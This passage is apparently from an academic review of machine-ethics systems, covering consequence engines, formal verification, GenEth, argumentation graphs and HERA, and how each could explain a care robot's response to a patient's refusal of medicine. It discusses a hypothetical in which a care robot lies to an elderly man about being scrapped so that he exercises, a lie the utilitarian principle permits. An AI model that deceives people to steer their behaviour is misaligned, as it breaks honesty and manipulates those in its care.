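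The engine scores the harm in each predicted outcome as 0 if the person or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among its safe actions as usual. Otherwise the engine keeps only the actions with the least harmful outcome for the person. Winfield's team tested this with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans. The robot diverted a single endangered "human" every time. When two were in danger, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

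The robots in these trials chose by adding up weighted scores for several factors, including danger to people, danger to the robot and distance to its goal. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine so that it filters the list of actions in stages. It first adds up the harm to humans under each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then does the same for harm to robots among those actions. Suppose that driving on lets a person fall (harm of 10) and leaves the robot unharmed (0), while stepping in causes a collision that harms both (4 each). The first stage discards driving on because 10 is more than 4, without considering harm to the robot.

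The engine outputs a shorter list of actions, with no message for the person in the robot's way. But it stores the predicted outcomes of each action, so a designer could use them to produce a faithful explanation, such as "I blocked your path because I predicted that you would fall, and I rank a fall as worse than a collision." The values are the scores and the priority of humans over robots, and the designers fix both in advance. Someone who would rather risk a fall than have a robot block her path could object to that explanation, but the engine gives her no way to change the scores.

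This method is poorly suited to the patient's refusal. A simulator may be able to predict a collision, but Dennis and Fisher note in their 2018 survey that simulation is not an effective way to establish risks to a person's autonomy. Dennis and colleagues admit that their scoring is too simple for conflicts between privacy and reporting in the home, partly because it treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. Sometimes a robot would do better to ask the person. Dennis and Fisher imagine a home robot that checks whether a smoker knows the dangers and, if he does, lets him smoke. A care robot could similarly ask the patient what she thinks will happen if she skips the dose.

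### What a proof can establish

Tests with robots cover only the situations the testers set up, so Dennis and colleagues used model checking, which automatically checks whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a program. This required a much simpler world, a five-by-five grid with one robot, two humans and a hole in the middle.

They proved that the robot always reaches its goal, and that if it has information that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, she does not fall. They could not prove that no human ever falls, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. A second tool calculated that one of the humans never fell and the other fell with a probability of about 72%. This figure was high largely because the robot moved to a far corner first.

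They then tested the engine alone, without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes, in which a human or a robot fell or collided with something. In every case, the engine chose an action that put a human in the hole only if all the other actions did too. This shows that the program follows the ranking its designers gave it.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) provides a better-known guarantee in related work on uncrewed aircraft. The software receives possible plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate. The researchers proved that the software never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it chooses the least unethical one. In one scenario, the aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and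 harm to people is ranked as worst, followed by harm to animals, to the aircraft and to property. The checks confirmed that the aircraft would land on an empty public road only if no empty field was available.

This guarantee covers only the violations that the system "knows" about, which limits it considerably. If the planning software doesn't register people in a field, the aircraft can land there without violating the theorem. A care robot with the same guarantee could still report a competent patient at once if nobody had entered the intrusion on her autonomy as a violation.

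The guarantee also does not establish that the ranking is right. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give an example from their own work in which it was wrong. They programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic moral thought that forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The house was supposed to evacuate people from a fire at night. They scored getting people to safety as +10 and using electricity to turn on the lights as −1. But people could leave only if they could see, so the lights were a means to the evacuation, and the software ruled the evacuation impermissible.

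The program was working as written. This example shows that a system can be wrong even when the people affected by it have read and approved its values, which some researchers argue is enough to make it correct. Most people would have approved a model in which electricity matters a little and lives matter a lot. Dennis and Fisher's earlier team could not agree on a satisfactory fix. The two now lean towards treating electricity use as a later effect of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means to the evacuation.

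They recommend checking chosen scenarios as well as the logic, for example by asking whether the house evacuates in every fire, day or night. An aide could help with this without reading any formulas. She could describe six patients who refuse medicine and see what the robot would do for each. A colleague with a different ethical framework might disagree with her about the right answers, but they would at least be discussing the robot's actual behaviour.

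### Robots that act first and keep readable rules

Arkin's weapons governor mainly checks the actions that other software proposes. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, argue that this is too passive, because doing nothing can also be wrong. They add a planner to the consequence engine. If every proposed action would leave a person close to danger, the planner generates new ones. In their demonstration, the new actions were moves to three points where the robot could intercept the person's path. The engine also simulates the new actions, and a decision module picks the best.

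Bremner and colleagues also replaced the weighted score used in an earlier version of their system, because it was hard for people to understand and for software to verify. The new decision module stores statements about the situation and applies explicit rules to them. They tested the module with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third, though they do not recommend these laws for real use. A person who reads the module's records can see that the robot risked damage to itself because every alternative put a human in more danger, whereas a weighted score would show her only each option's total, such as 7.2 or 6.9.

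The rules work only if the comparisons between actions are consistent. If one action is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. The supplement by Bremner and colleagues includes informal proofs of this that assume distances behave in the usual way, which is reasonable when "better" means farther from a hole. Moral comparisons may not be consistent in this way. An aide might think a warning is better than leaving the matter because it prevents harm, telling the supervisor is better than a warning because the supervisor has more experience, and leaving the matter is better than telling the supervisor because it respects the patient. The robot's rule would then not apply because no action is best. This would be a problem for an autonomous robot, but a decision-support system could show the aide that her comparisons form a circle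 and let her decide.

Here the designers choose the ethical code, and anyone who can read simple rules can inspect it. A user with a different ethical framework can identify the rule she rejects, which she couldn't do with a weighted score, but she needs a programmer to change it. Readers can similarly inspect the principle used by the Andersons' eldercare robot, which learned it from ethicists' judgments about cases.

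### A governor that learned its values

By contrast, *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, March 2026) presents a design that uses a small language model to judge a written description of what a robot arm is about to do. A neuro-symbolic system combines a trained neural network with explicit rules or logic. The language model was trained on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of behaviour, each labelled as morally acceptable or not.

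The model estimates how likely it is that the action is unsafe, and the governor turns this into a risk score:

risk = 0.6 × (probability of "unsafe") + 0.2 × (1 − probability of the likelier label) + 0.2 × (variance of the two probabilities)

If the score is below a fixed threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position. For a task that the model rates as 80% likely to be unsafe, the first term contributes 0.48, the second adds 0.04, and the third brings the total to about 0.55. The second term raises the score when the model is unsure, while the third raises it when the model is confident, because the two probabilities vary most when one of them is close to 1. The two terms therefore partly cancel, and a person who saw only the total could not tell which of them had mattered.

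On test descriptions, the model recognised 1,173 acceptable actions and 866 unacceptable ones, an accuracy of about 73%. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions, or roughly a third, and wrongly flagged 324 acceptable ones, or about a fifth. A conservative safety filter, as the designers call the governor, should miss fewer dangers than this, even if it raises more false alarms. A lower threshold might help. During training, the error on new examples rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 while the error on the training examples fell almost to zero, a typical sign that a model has memorised its examples. The trials of the arm were simulations, in which tasks that might injure someone consistently received high scores.

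Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut claim that their governor is easier to interpret than a purely data-driven filter. The formula and the threshold are easy to read, but the moral judgment takes place inside the language model. The model's values come from the people who labelled its training examples, and nobody can read them as rules. An aide who saw "risk 0.55" next to a plan to tell the supervisor could not tell whether the score came from the breach of privacy, the pressure on the patient or simply the word "refused".

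### The objection to a fixed code

People with different ethical frameworks might object to all of these machines because a governor applies one code to everyone who deals with it, including those who reject the code. Peter Asaro made a version of this point when he observed that a robot built to follow an existing policy enforces a particular morality. Arkin and colleagues accept this description and reply that in their case the morality comes from international conventions.

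That reply works better for soldiers than for patients. Soldiers have a duty to follow the laws of war whatever they think of them, so a robot that enforces those laws gives them no new moral duty. A patient who moves into a care home has not agreed to rank safety over autonomy, and she may belong to a tradition that ranks them the other way. The home's managers can write a policy for the robot, but this does not settle whether she has reason to accept it.

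A better defence of fixed codes is that people can inspect them. Arkin and colleagues quote Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 that as long as a machine represents its facts and rules in symbols, people can check what it has stored and correct it. When everyone can read a code, people can criticise it from any ethical framework. The utilitarian can object that it ignores consequences, and the patient's family can object that it treats her like a child. They cannot do this with a system whose values are spread across millions of learned numbers, even if it gives better advice.

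Still, inspecting a system's rules helps only people who can understand them and act on what they find. As the smart home case shows, even experts can read a set of rules and miss its consequences. An aide who finds a rule she rejects usually cannot change it herself, but if the system only advises her, she can set its advice aside that night.

### Recorders and levels of transparency

Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an ethical black box, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store what the robot's sensors detected and how its control software responded, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision after something went wrong. Bremner and colleagues built one into their system, where it logs data from the simulator, the planner and the decision module. They want outsiders to have access to such records, and they complain that carmakers have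 let only their own experts see the data from partly automated vehicles.

They also argue that sensor data alone would not be enough, because a reader must be able to follow the reasoning from the data to the decision. The readable rules of their decision module make this possible. A black box attached to the 2026 governor could record every score, but an investigator might still be unable to say why the model had produced it. In a care home, the recorder would also raise a moral problem, because a log showing that a patient refused her medicine on eleven nights is sensitive, and she might object to the log more than to the warnings.

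A recorder helps investigators but does little for the aide who has to decide tonight. IEEE 7001, a standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, recognizes that different groups need different forms of transparency. It therefore has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

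For users, level 1 calls for accessible information with examples of how the system behaves, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask the system to explain what it has just done, so the aide could ask why the robot warned her patient. At level 4 she can ask what it would do in another situation, such as if the medicine were a vitamin tablet. Level 5 requires continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and circumstances. Level 4 comes closest to showing the aide what would change the result, but the robot could answer her question about the vitamin tablet with "I would leave the matter", which mentions neither harm nor autonomy.

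## How can a conflict between duties be turned into an explanation?

A robot can mention harm or autonomy in its answers only if its program describes the options in those terms. The care robot that Liao and colleagues analyse describes its options this way, using short lists of whole numbers. The lists are small enough to check by hand, so a reader can follow every step from a refused medicine to the advice to warn the patient.

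### The refusal in numbers

The robot registers ten yes-or-no facts about its situation. When the patient refuses, four of them are true: it is time for her medicine, the robot has reminded her, she has refused, and the robot's battery is full. A decision tree, a branching series of questions about these facts, then produces a duty vector for each action. The vector is a list of scores for how far the action satisfies or violates each of the seven duties. A score of 1 means the action satisfies the duty to some degree, 2 means it satisfies it to a large degree, 0 means it neither satisfies nor violates it, and a negative score means it violates it.

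| Duty | Warn the patient | Tell the supervisor | Leave the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintain readiness | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vector for a warning, read from top to bottom, is (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, −1, 0). Three rows contain only zeros, so they do not affect the choice. The robot could also remind the patient again, try to engage her or charge its battery, but each of these actions scores −1 on both harm and good.

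The table scores leaving the matter at 0 for autonomy and 1 for the patient's good, and Liao and colleagues do not explain either score. An aide would probably expect a high score for autonomy, because this option honours the patient's refusal, and a low one for her good, because she goes without her medicine. The decision tree comes from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, so the scores rest on that person's judgment.

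### How GenEth learns a principle

The robot cannot decide from the scores alone whether to warn the patient or leave the matter, because each option does better on some duties. It also needs a principle, which a program called GenEth learned from ethicists' verdicts on pairs of actions. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) explains the method with a car that can take control from its driver.

In the first case, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicists judged that the car should not take over. Both options score the same on preventing a collision and staying in lane, but on respect for autonomy, leaving the driver in control scores 1 and taking over scores −1. GenEth subtracts the worse action's vector of scores from the better one's and stores the difference, (0, 0, 2), as a positive case. It stores the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as a negative case, which the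 principle must reject.

The program starts with the principle (−2, −2, −2), which accepts every difference because each number is a minimum set as low as possible. It then raises the minimums until the principle rejects the negative case but still accepts the positive one. Here, requiring at least −1 on autonomy is enough.

In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The principle wrongly rejects the difference, (0, 2, −2), and wrongly accepts its reverse, (0, −2, 2). GenEth corrects the principle by adding a minimum of −1 for staying in lane to the existing clause and writing a second clause that accepts any action at least one degree better at staying in lane. A difference now has to satisfy only one of the two clauses.

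Two cases with identical scores cannot have opposite verdicts, so if ethicists judge them differently, they have to find a duty or a degree that separates them. Suppose ethicists said "warn" for a refused blood thinner and "leave it" for a refused vitamin tablet but scored both the same. They would have to record a greater harm from refusing the blood thinner. The duties and their scales therefore come from the cases. Anderson and Anderson add that when ethicists disagree, the program shows whether they disagree about which features are present, how strongly they are present, or how much each should count.

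The method needs cases on which ethicists agree. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), which describes the robot these numbers come from, predicts such agreement in many of the areas where people will use autonomous machines. Ethicists may agree on when to charge a battery, but they seem less likely to agree on how to respond to a competent adult's refusal.

Minimums that GenEth has never raised can mislead a reader. Even after four cases, one clause for the car ranks an action higher if it keeps the car better in its lane, whatever happens to the people nearby. No ethicist had said that staying in lane matters more than people's lives. GenEth raises a minimum only when a case requires it, and no case had yet involved a choice between staying in lane and avoiding a collision. Presenting this clause as a moral ranking would describe the program accurately but misreport the ethicists' views.

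### Two comparisons in full

The care robot's principle has ten clauses of the same kind, one per row, labelled u1 to u10. One action is preferable to another if the difference between their vectors meets every minimum in at least one clause. Dennis and Fisher picture this as a space with one dimension for each duty, which the principle divides into regions. GenEth can explain a choice by stating how two options compared on each duty and citing the principle.

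Warning the patient and telling the supervisor differ only in autonomy, where warning scores −1 and telling scores −2. Subtracting the scores for telling from those for warning gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). This satisfies clause u5, (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which requires an action to be no worse on any duty, except that it may be one degree worse on readiness. The reverse difference has −1 for autonomy and satisfies no clause, so warning the patient is the preferred action.

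Liao and colleagues cite u5 for this result, but the difference also meets u3, which requires a lead of at least one degree on autonomy and supports the same verdict. For the aide, u3 would be the better explanation because it identifies the duty on which the two options differ.

Warning and leaving the matter differ in four duties, and this time the relevant clause is u7.

| Duty | Warning minus leaving the matter | Minimum in u7 |
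|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 1 | −4 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | 2 | 1 |
| Maximise good to the patient | −2 | −2 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | −4 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 |

Every difference meets the minimum beside it, so the warning is again preferred. These differences satisfy no other clause, and reversing them satisfies no clause at all.

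The minimum of −4 for autonomy sets no limit, because scores on that duty run from −2 to 2 and no difference can be lower than −4. Even if the warning scored −2 on autonomy and leaving the matter scored 2, the robot would still advise a warning, so an aide could not change the advice by disputing the autonomy scores. As with the car, the −4 could reflect a considered ranking of harm above autonomy, or it could mean that nobody entered a case in which the intrusion went too far.

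Harm does change the advice. If missing the dose carried no risk, both options would score 0 on harm, and the difference of 0 would fall short of the 1 that u7 requires. The reverse difference would be (0, −1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0), which meets u5, so the robot would leave the patient alone. An aide would want to know this, but the robot cannot apply it to her patient because none of its ten facts records which medicine the patient refused or whether the patient understands the risk. Until a designer adds such a fact, the robot will give the same scores whether the patient refuses a vitamin tablet or a blood thinner.

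### Why the principle is not a set of weights

"Harm weighs more than autonomy" is an incomplete summary of the principle. A system with fixed weights would multiply the score for each duty by that duty's weight and add up the results. With a large enough weight for harm, it would reproduce both comparisons above, but it could not reproduce the whole principle.

Readiness shows why fixed weights cannot reproduce the robot's preferences. If two actions differ only by one degree of readiness, u5 accepts the difference in both directions, so neither action is preferable. With fixed weights, this could happen only if readiness had a weight of zero. But under u9, a lead of four degrees on readiness beats a lead of two degrees on the patient's good. A duty with zero weight could not do this, because the patient's good has some weight, since one degree of it decides between otherwise equal actions.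 In effect, the robot ignores a small difference in readiness but lets a very large one decide.

Liao and colleagues say that the duties need not be equally weighted or form a weighted hierarchy, so the principle must determine which duty is paramount in each context. One list of weights therefore cannot explain the robot's advice. Because the principle always compares two actions, it is better suited to a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason the system chose one action over another. Such an explanation can also be short. When Liao and colleagues explain why the robot did not charge its battery, they leave out the patient's good, on which charging and warning score the same.

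### From comparisons to an argument graph

Liao and colleagues produce explanations by turning the comparisons into arguments. They use assumption-based argumentation, a formal method in which arguments rest on assumptions that other arguments can attack. Here the assumption is that the consequences described by an action's duty vector are acceptable. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument in its favour, such as "The consequences of a warning are acceptable, so warn her."

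The comparisons provide arguments against actions. Given the consequences of a warning, the consequences of telling the supervisor are unacceptable under u5, and those of leaving the matter are unacceptable under u7. Under u7, telling the supervisor is also better than leaving the matter, which gives another argument against leaving it.

One argument attacks another if it contradicts an assumption the other depends on. The argument from u5 therefore attacks both the argument for telling the supervisor and the argument that uses telling her as a reason against leaving the matter, because both assume that the consequences of telling her are acceptable. Leaving the matter still fails, because another argument uses the warning as a reason against it. No argument in the graph concludes that the consequences of a warning are unacceptable, so the argument for the warning has no attacker and survives.

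The full graph, which includes charging the battery, has ten arguments. Four survive: the argument for the warning and three that use the warning against its rivals. The standard methods for deciding which arguments survive sometimes give different results, but here they all give the same one because no chain of attacks leads back to its start.

The aide could then read: "Warn her. Leaving the matter would respect her choice but expose her to some harm, and the system ranks preventing harm above respecting her choice. Telling the supervisor now would prevent no more harm than a warning and would interfere more with her choice." This compares the warning with both alternatives. Liao and colleagues' own explanation rests on the harm a warning prevents, so it cannot explain why the robot did not go straight to the supervisor, which would prevent the same amount of harm.

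The method can also resolve conflicting reports about the facts. In another example, the robot's sensors report that its battery is both low and fully charged, and that the battery is abnormal. The abnormality undercuts the "fully charged" reading, so the robot treats the battery as low. A designer could use similar rules when a patient seems to have refused but may not have heard the reminder.

### What the aide still cannot see

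The sentence does not explain why preventing harm scored 1 and not 2. The aide could trace the score to the decision tree, and the tree to the ethicist's examples, but she would find no reasons there. If she thinks a missed blood thinner deserves a 2, she can dispute the score but not the reasoning behind it.

The aide also can't see the cases behind u7. Anderson and Anderson say that a system could trace each clause to its cases and offer them as further justification, and GenEth's screen shows the ethicist a graph linking the two. Liao and colleagues leave this link out of their explanations and name it as future work. The link would be worth adding because an aide may find it easier to judge whether her patient resembles an earlier one than to judge a row of minimums.

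They aimed their remark about opaque deductions at rival systems based on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They think arguments may work better. But their graph also consists of deductions, with labels such as u7 among the premises, and they did not test it on users. The sentence for the aide is readable because someone translated the graph into ordinary English, and a poor translation could be as opaque as a proof.

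### One graph, two audiences

The robot's graph gives every user the same answer because the principle is built into it. An aide who ranks autonomy first can't see what would follow from her own ranking. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon makes the answer depend on who is judging. In his example, two people disagree about raising income tax. One wants to promote equality, and the other wants to reward enterprise. Each can accept that the other has a good argument and still reject its conclusion, because they rank the two values differently.

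In his framework, each argument promotes or defends one value. The audience is the people judging the dispute, and the formal model represents them as a ranking of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's.

Two arguments from the care case attack each other. "Warn her, because missing the dose may harm her" promotes the prevention of harm, while "Leave the matter, because a competent adult has refused" promotes autonomy. If an aide ranks preventing harm first, the attack from autonomy fails and the attack from harm prevention succeeds, so she should warn the patient. If she ranks autonomy first, the opposite happens, and she should leave the matter. Two aides can therefore look at the same graph and reach different conclusions without either making a logical mistake. If an aide has not ranked the two values, both attacks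 succeed and she is left with two defensible positions.

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it survives under every ranking of the values. A factual argument can make another argument objectively acceptable, because in his framework it can defeat any other argument, whatever value that argument promotes. Suppose the pharmacist adds that the patient can safely take the dose tonight. This defeats the argument from harm, so both aides should now leave the matter, even though they still rank the values differently.

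His main example shows how fragile such agreement can be. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. With six arguments in the graph, audiences that put life first and audiences that put property first both conclude that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it. But this agreement depends on the argument that Hal is endangering Carla's life. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, that argument no longer applies, and the conclusion again depends on which value the audience puts first.

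Bench-Capon also works out where a person should add an argument to get the result she wants. This is useful in an open debate, but a designer could use the same technique to make a contested answer look objectively acceptable. An aide would not notice an argument missing from the screen, though she would have some protection if she could add her own.

*Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) draws one graph for each of the six possible rankings of three values. Seven duties have 5,040 possible rankings, too many for a system to show every audience's answer. But most of the differences between these rankings would not matter in the refusal case, where three of the duties have only zeros.

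The framework also does not represent how much an action promotes a value, which matters when the aide compares a warning with telling the supervisor. The arguments for both actions promote preventing harm, so a ranking of values cannot separate them. Someone could add an argument from autonomy against telling the supervisor, but if the aide ranks preventing harm first, that attack fails even though telling the supervisor prevents no more harm than a warning. Liao and colleagues' scores handle this comparison correctly because autonomy can decide between actions that score the same on harm.

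### Putting the weights on the facts

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) apply a related method to a care robot whose patient refuses medication. Without weights, their graph has two consistent solutions. The robot can give the medicine, which upholds beneficence, or withhold it, which upholds autonomy. They want the software to set out the conflict and leave a person to resolve it.

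They then add weights to the facts and deliberately leave the principles unweighted. In their example, the risk to the patient gets 7 out of 10, and her refusal gets 9 because she is very reluctant. The result slightly favours respecting the refusal, and a human operator can override it. The program also lists a solution that keeps both principles by tolerating the conflict between them, and it scores this inconsistency at 7 so that users can see how serious it is before accepting it.

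Keeping weights off the principles is difficult because comparing a 7 for risk with a 9 for reluctance assumes that a point of one matters as much as a point of the other, which is a moral judgment. The patient in the example also has reduced mental capacity, which raises her risk score but does not lower the weight of her refusal. A confused patient's strong protest could therefore count for more than a competent patient's quiet refusal, although under most accounts of autonomy it should count for less. Labelling the 9 "strength of refusal" on the screen would at least let an aide notice the problem.

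### The same arguments for deciding and explaining

In Liao and colleagues' design, the robot first sorts its actions by the principle, and the graph then represents that process. They prove that the actions that survive in the graph are exactly those the sorting can put first, so the explanation cannot recommend an action the robot would not take. Baum and colleagues would remove this separation between deciding and explaining by having the robot store the graph it decides with. They describe explanations as a "byproduct" of deciding.

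The plan has three steps and allows for uncertainty about the facts. The robot first lists the possible situations and, for each one, the principles that apply and the options those principles permit. It then gathers the arguments for each option and adds up their strengths. An argument's strength is the probability of its situation multiplied by the importance of its principle. Finally, the robot adds a score for how well each option serves its practical goals and chooses the option with the highest total.

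Suppose there is a 30% chance that the refused tablet is a blood thinner. A principle against serious harm, with an importance of 10, supports a warning only in that case, so its strength is 30% of 10, or 3. A principle of respecting refusals, with an importance of 4, supports leaving the matter alone in every case, so its strength is 4. If the options are equally practical, the robot leaves the matter alone. At a 50% chance, the strength of the first principle would rise to 5, and the robot would give the warning. The graph stores the probability and the importance separately, so the aide can tell whether to check the label on the bottle or argue about the value of autonomy.

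The last step complicates the explanation because practical value can outweigh moral support. Baum and colleagues give an example in which one option has moral support of 18 and practical value of 3, while another has 10 for each. The first wins by 21 to 20. If the second option's practical value rose to 12, it would win by 22 to 21 despite its weaker moral support. An explanation that listed only the moral arguments would then be unfaithful, because it would omit the practical value that decided the outcome.

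Baum and colleagues accept that this way of weighing reasons rules out strong guarantees, such as that the robot will always try to save a life when there is any hope. They would keep strict rules for especially dangerous uses, such as armed robots. They also leave open how to extract a useful explanation from the graph, which may be harder. Ten uncertain yes-or-no facts can produce 1,024 cases, each with an argument for every principle that applies. The aide can read perhaps three of these arguments before she has to act. If the selection omits the one that decided the outcome, the explanation will mislead her even though the full record is accurate.

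## How can one decision be explained under several ethical frameworks?

People with different ethical frameworks would pick different arguments if they had to choose three out of a thousand, because they would use different standards. A system could instead work out its advice separately under each framework and show the results side by side. An aide who cares most about consequences could then read one answer and a Kantian colleague another, both about the same patient and the same options.

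In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a software library for assessing a plan under several ethical principles. They argue that a plan permitted by several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people, and that when the principles conflict, a robot can hesitate and ask a person what is right. They also want to give different robots different moral outlooks. For decision support, the conflicts are probably the most useful output, because they show users when they have a real choice to make.

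### One causal model, several principles

Every judgment in HERA starts from a causal model written by a person. The model lists the available actions, their consequences, which consequences cause which others, the agent's intentions, and a number for how good or bad each action or consequence is. One event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Each ethical principle is a logical formula, and the software checks whether an action in the model satisfies it.

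In one example, a care robot tries to get an elderly man, Mr. Smith, to exercise. It lies to him, saying that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. He believes the lie, exercises every day and becomes healthy. The model scores his false belief as −1, his good health as 5 and poor health as −5.

The utilitarian principle permits whichever option has the highest total utility. Lying scores 4, and not lying leaves Mr. Smith in poor health, so the robot should lie.

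The principle of double effect, which did not work as intended in Dennis and Fisher's smart home, sets five conditions. The act itself must not be bad, the agent must intend something good, the agent must intend nothing bad, no bad consequence may be the means to a good one, and the good must outweigh the bad. The principle forbids the robot's lie because Mr. Smith's false belief is a bad consequence that the robot uses to get him to exercise. IMMANUEL, the robot on which Lindner and colleagues run HERA, can give this reason aloud.

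A third principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, forbids an option only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. It permits both lying and not lying, since lying gives Mr. Smith better health and not lying gives him true beliefs.

All three verdicts come from the same model, so a reader knows that they differ only because of the principles. But a mistake in the model affects every verdict, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that the agent cannot revise its causal model when circumstances change. The definition of a cause can also produce odd results. In another example, a boat will sink unless the crew throw the heaviest person overboard. The principle of double effect permits this because he would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard does not count as causing his death. Many people who accept the principle would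 reject that reason.

### Using people merely as means

Kant wrote that people must never treat humanity merely as a means, but always also as an end. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) turns this into a test by adding to the model a list of the people involved and a record of who gains or loses from each event. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none harms her. It treats her as a means if something it brings about affects her and helps achieve one of its goals. The formula permits an action if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

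A broader definition counts a person as a means if any direct consequence of the action affects her. The two definitions lead to different conclusions in the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it will kill one. Under the narrow definition, the bystander may divert the trolley because the one person's death does nothing to save the five, so he is not a means. The broader definition does count him as a means, so the bystander may not divert it. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of definition to whoever builds the model.

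In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. Everyone gains, so utilitarianism and double effect both permit the gift. The Kantian formula forbids it because Alice's happiness is not one of Bob's goals, but permits it if he adds that goal. An explanation under the Kantian formula therefore has to identify a person and what the agent wanted for her, which a list of benefits and harms cannot show.

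The formula leaves out consent, although Kantian philosophers such as Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard link the wrong of using people to their inability to consent to what is done to them. If a surgeon amputated Bob's leg to save his life after Bob had refused, the formula would permit the operation because the surgeon's goal would still benefit Bob. It would also permit the lie to Mr. Smith, since he benefits from the robot's goal, although Kant notoriously condemned even well-meant lies. Lindner and Bentzen say they do not aim to give a correct reading of Kant. But an aide who saw the name "Kant" beside a verdict would not know this, so even an explanation that accurately described the formula could misrepresent Kant.

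Kant also stated his principle as a test of whether everyone could act on the same rule. HERA's Kantian module does not cover that version, but *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) proposes a separate logic for it. Two systems described as Kantian could therefore give different answers.

### How the software extracts reasons

When a moral verdict comes from a long formula, people can't tell from the verdict alone which part of the formula mattered. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, by Lindner and Möllney, describes how the HERA software searches for two kinds of reason. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict whatever else is true. A necessary reason is a minimal condition without which the verdict would have been different. The software gives priority to necessary reasons that are also part of a sufficient reason,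 because these tend to be short.

They demonstrate this on a trolley problem with one person on each track, using a do-no-harm principle that forbids any action that causes something bad. Pulling the lever is wrong because the second person's death is bad and pulling causes it. Each of these two facts is also a necessary reason, since the principle would not forbid pulling if either were false.

Some verdicts have no short reason of this kind. If pulling the lever would kill two people, either death is enough to forbid it, so saving only one would not change the verdict. The same could happen in the care case if telling the supervisor both pressured the patient and exposed private information. A screen that showed only the loss of privacy would wrongly suggest that a more discreet report would be acceptable.

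Different ethical principles count different things as reasons. A utilitarian reason compares the total utility of the options. For the Kantian formula, HERA can determine separately whether an action treats a named person as a means and whether it treats them as an end. Under double effect, the reason is whichever condition the action failed, but extracting reasons under this principle took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, which is too long for an aide standing at a patient's door.

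HERA's deontological principle gives the least informative reason. It permits any act that is not bad in itself, and the modeller decides whether an act is bad by assigning it a number. Lindner and Möllney score pulling the lever as neutral, so their principle permits it. They acknowledge that deontology forbids pulling according to many textbooks, and that scoring the act as bad would reproduce that answer. "Pulling is permissible because it is not inherently bad" is a faithful explanation, but it reports only the modeller's opinion.

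### Letting the user propose an alternative

An aide who disagrees with the advice usually has another option in mind. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for her to name that option. She might ask, "Why warn her rather than leave the matter?" and choose a principle to test the answer against.

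The system turns her alternative into a constraint and looks for a plan that satisfies both the constraint and the principle. For deontology, it removes every action scored as bad; for do-no-harm, it tracks which harms the plan itself produces; and for utilitarianism, it starts with the best conceivable outcome and works down until it finds one it can reach. If no acceptable plan contains her alternative, it drops the principle and plans again so it can still explain what is wrong with her suggestion. It then extracts the reasons for both plans and states how they differ. She can ask again with another alternative or principle.

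These principles apply to whole plans. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) show in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that a utilitarian robot that judged each step alone could never accept a small loss now for a large benefit later. In the refusal case, a warning may be only the first step of a plan that ends with a report to the supervisor, and an explanation of the warning alone would leave out the report.

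Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations on people recruited online and analysed 245 responses. Participants read a robot's verdict on the trolley problem and an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Some explanations covered only pulling the lever, while others contrasted it with doing nothing. Participants then predicted the robot's verdict on a new case, in which the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a bridge.

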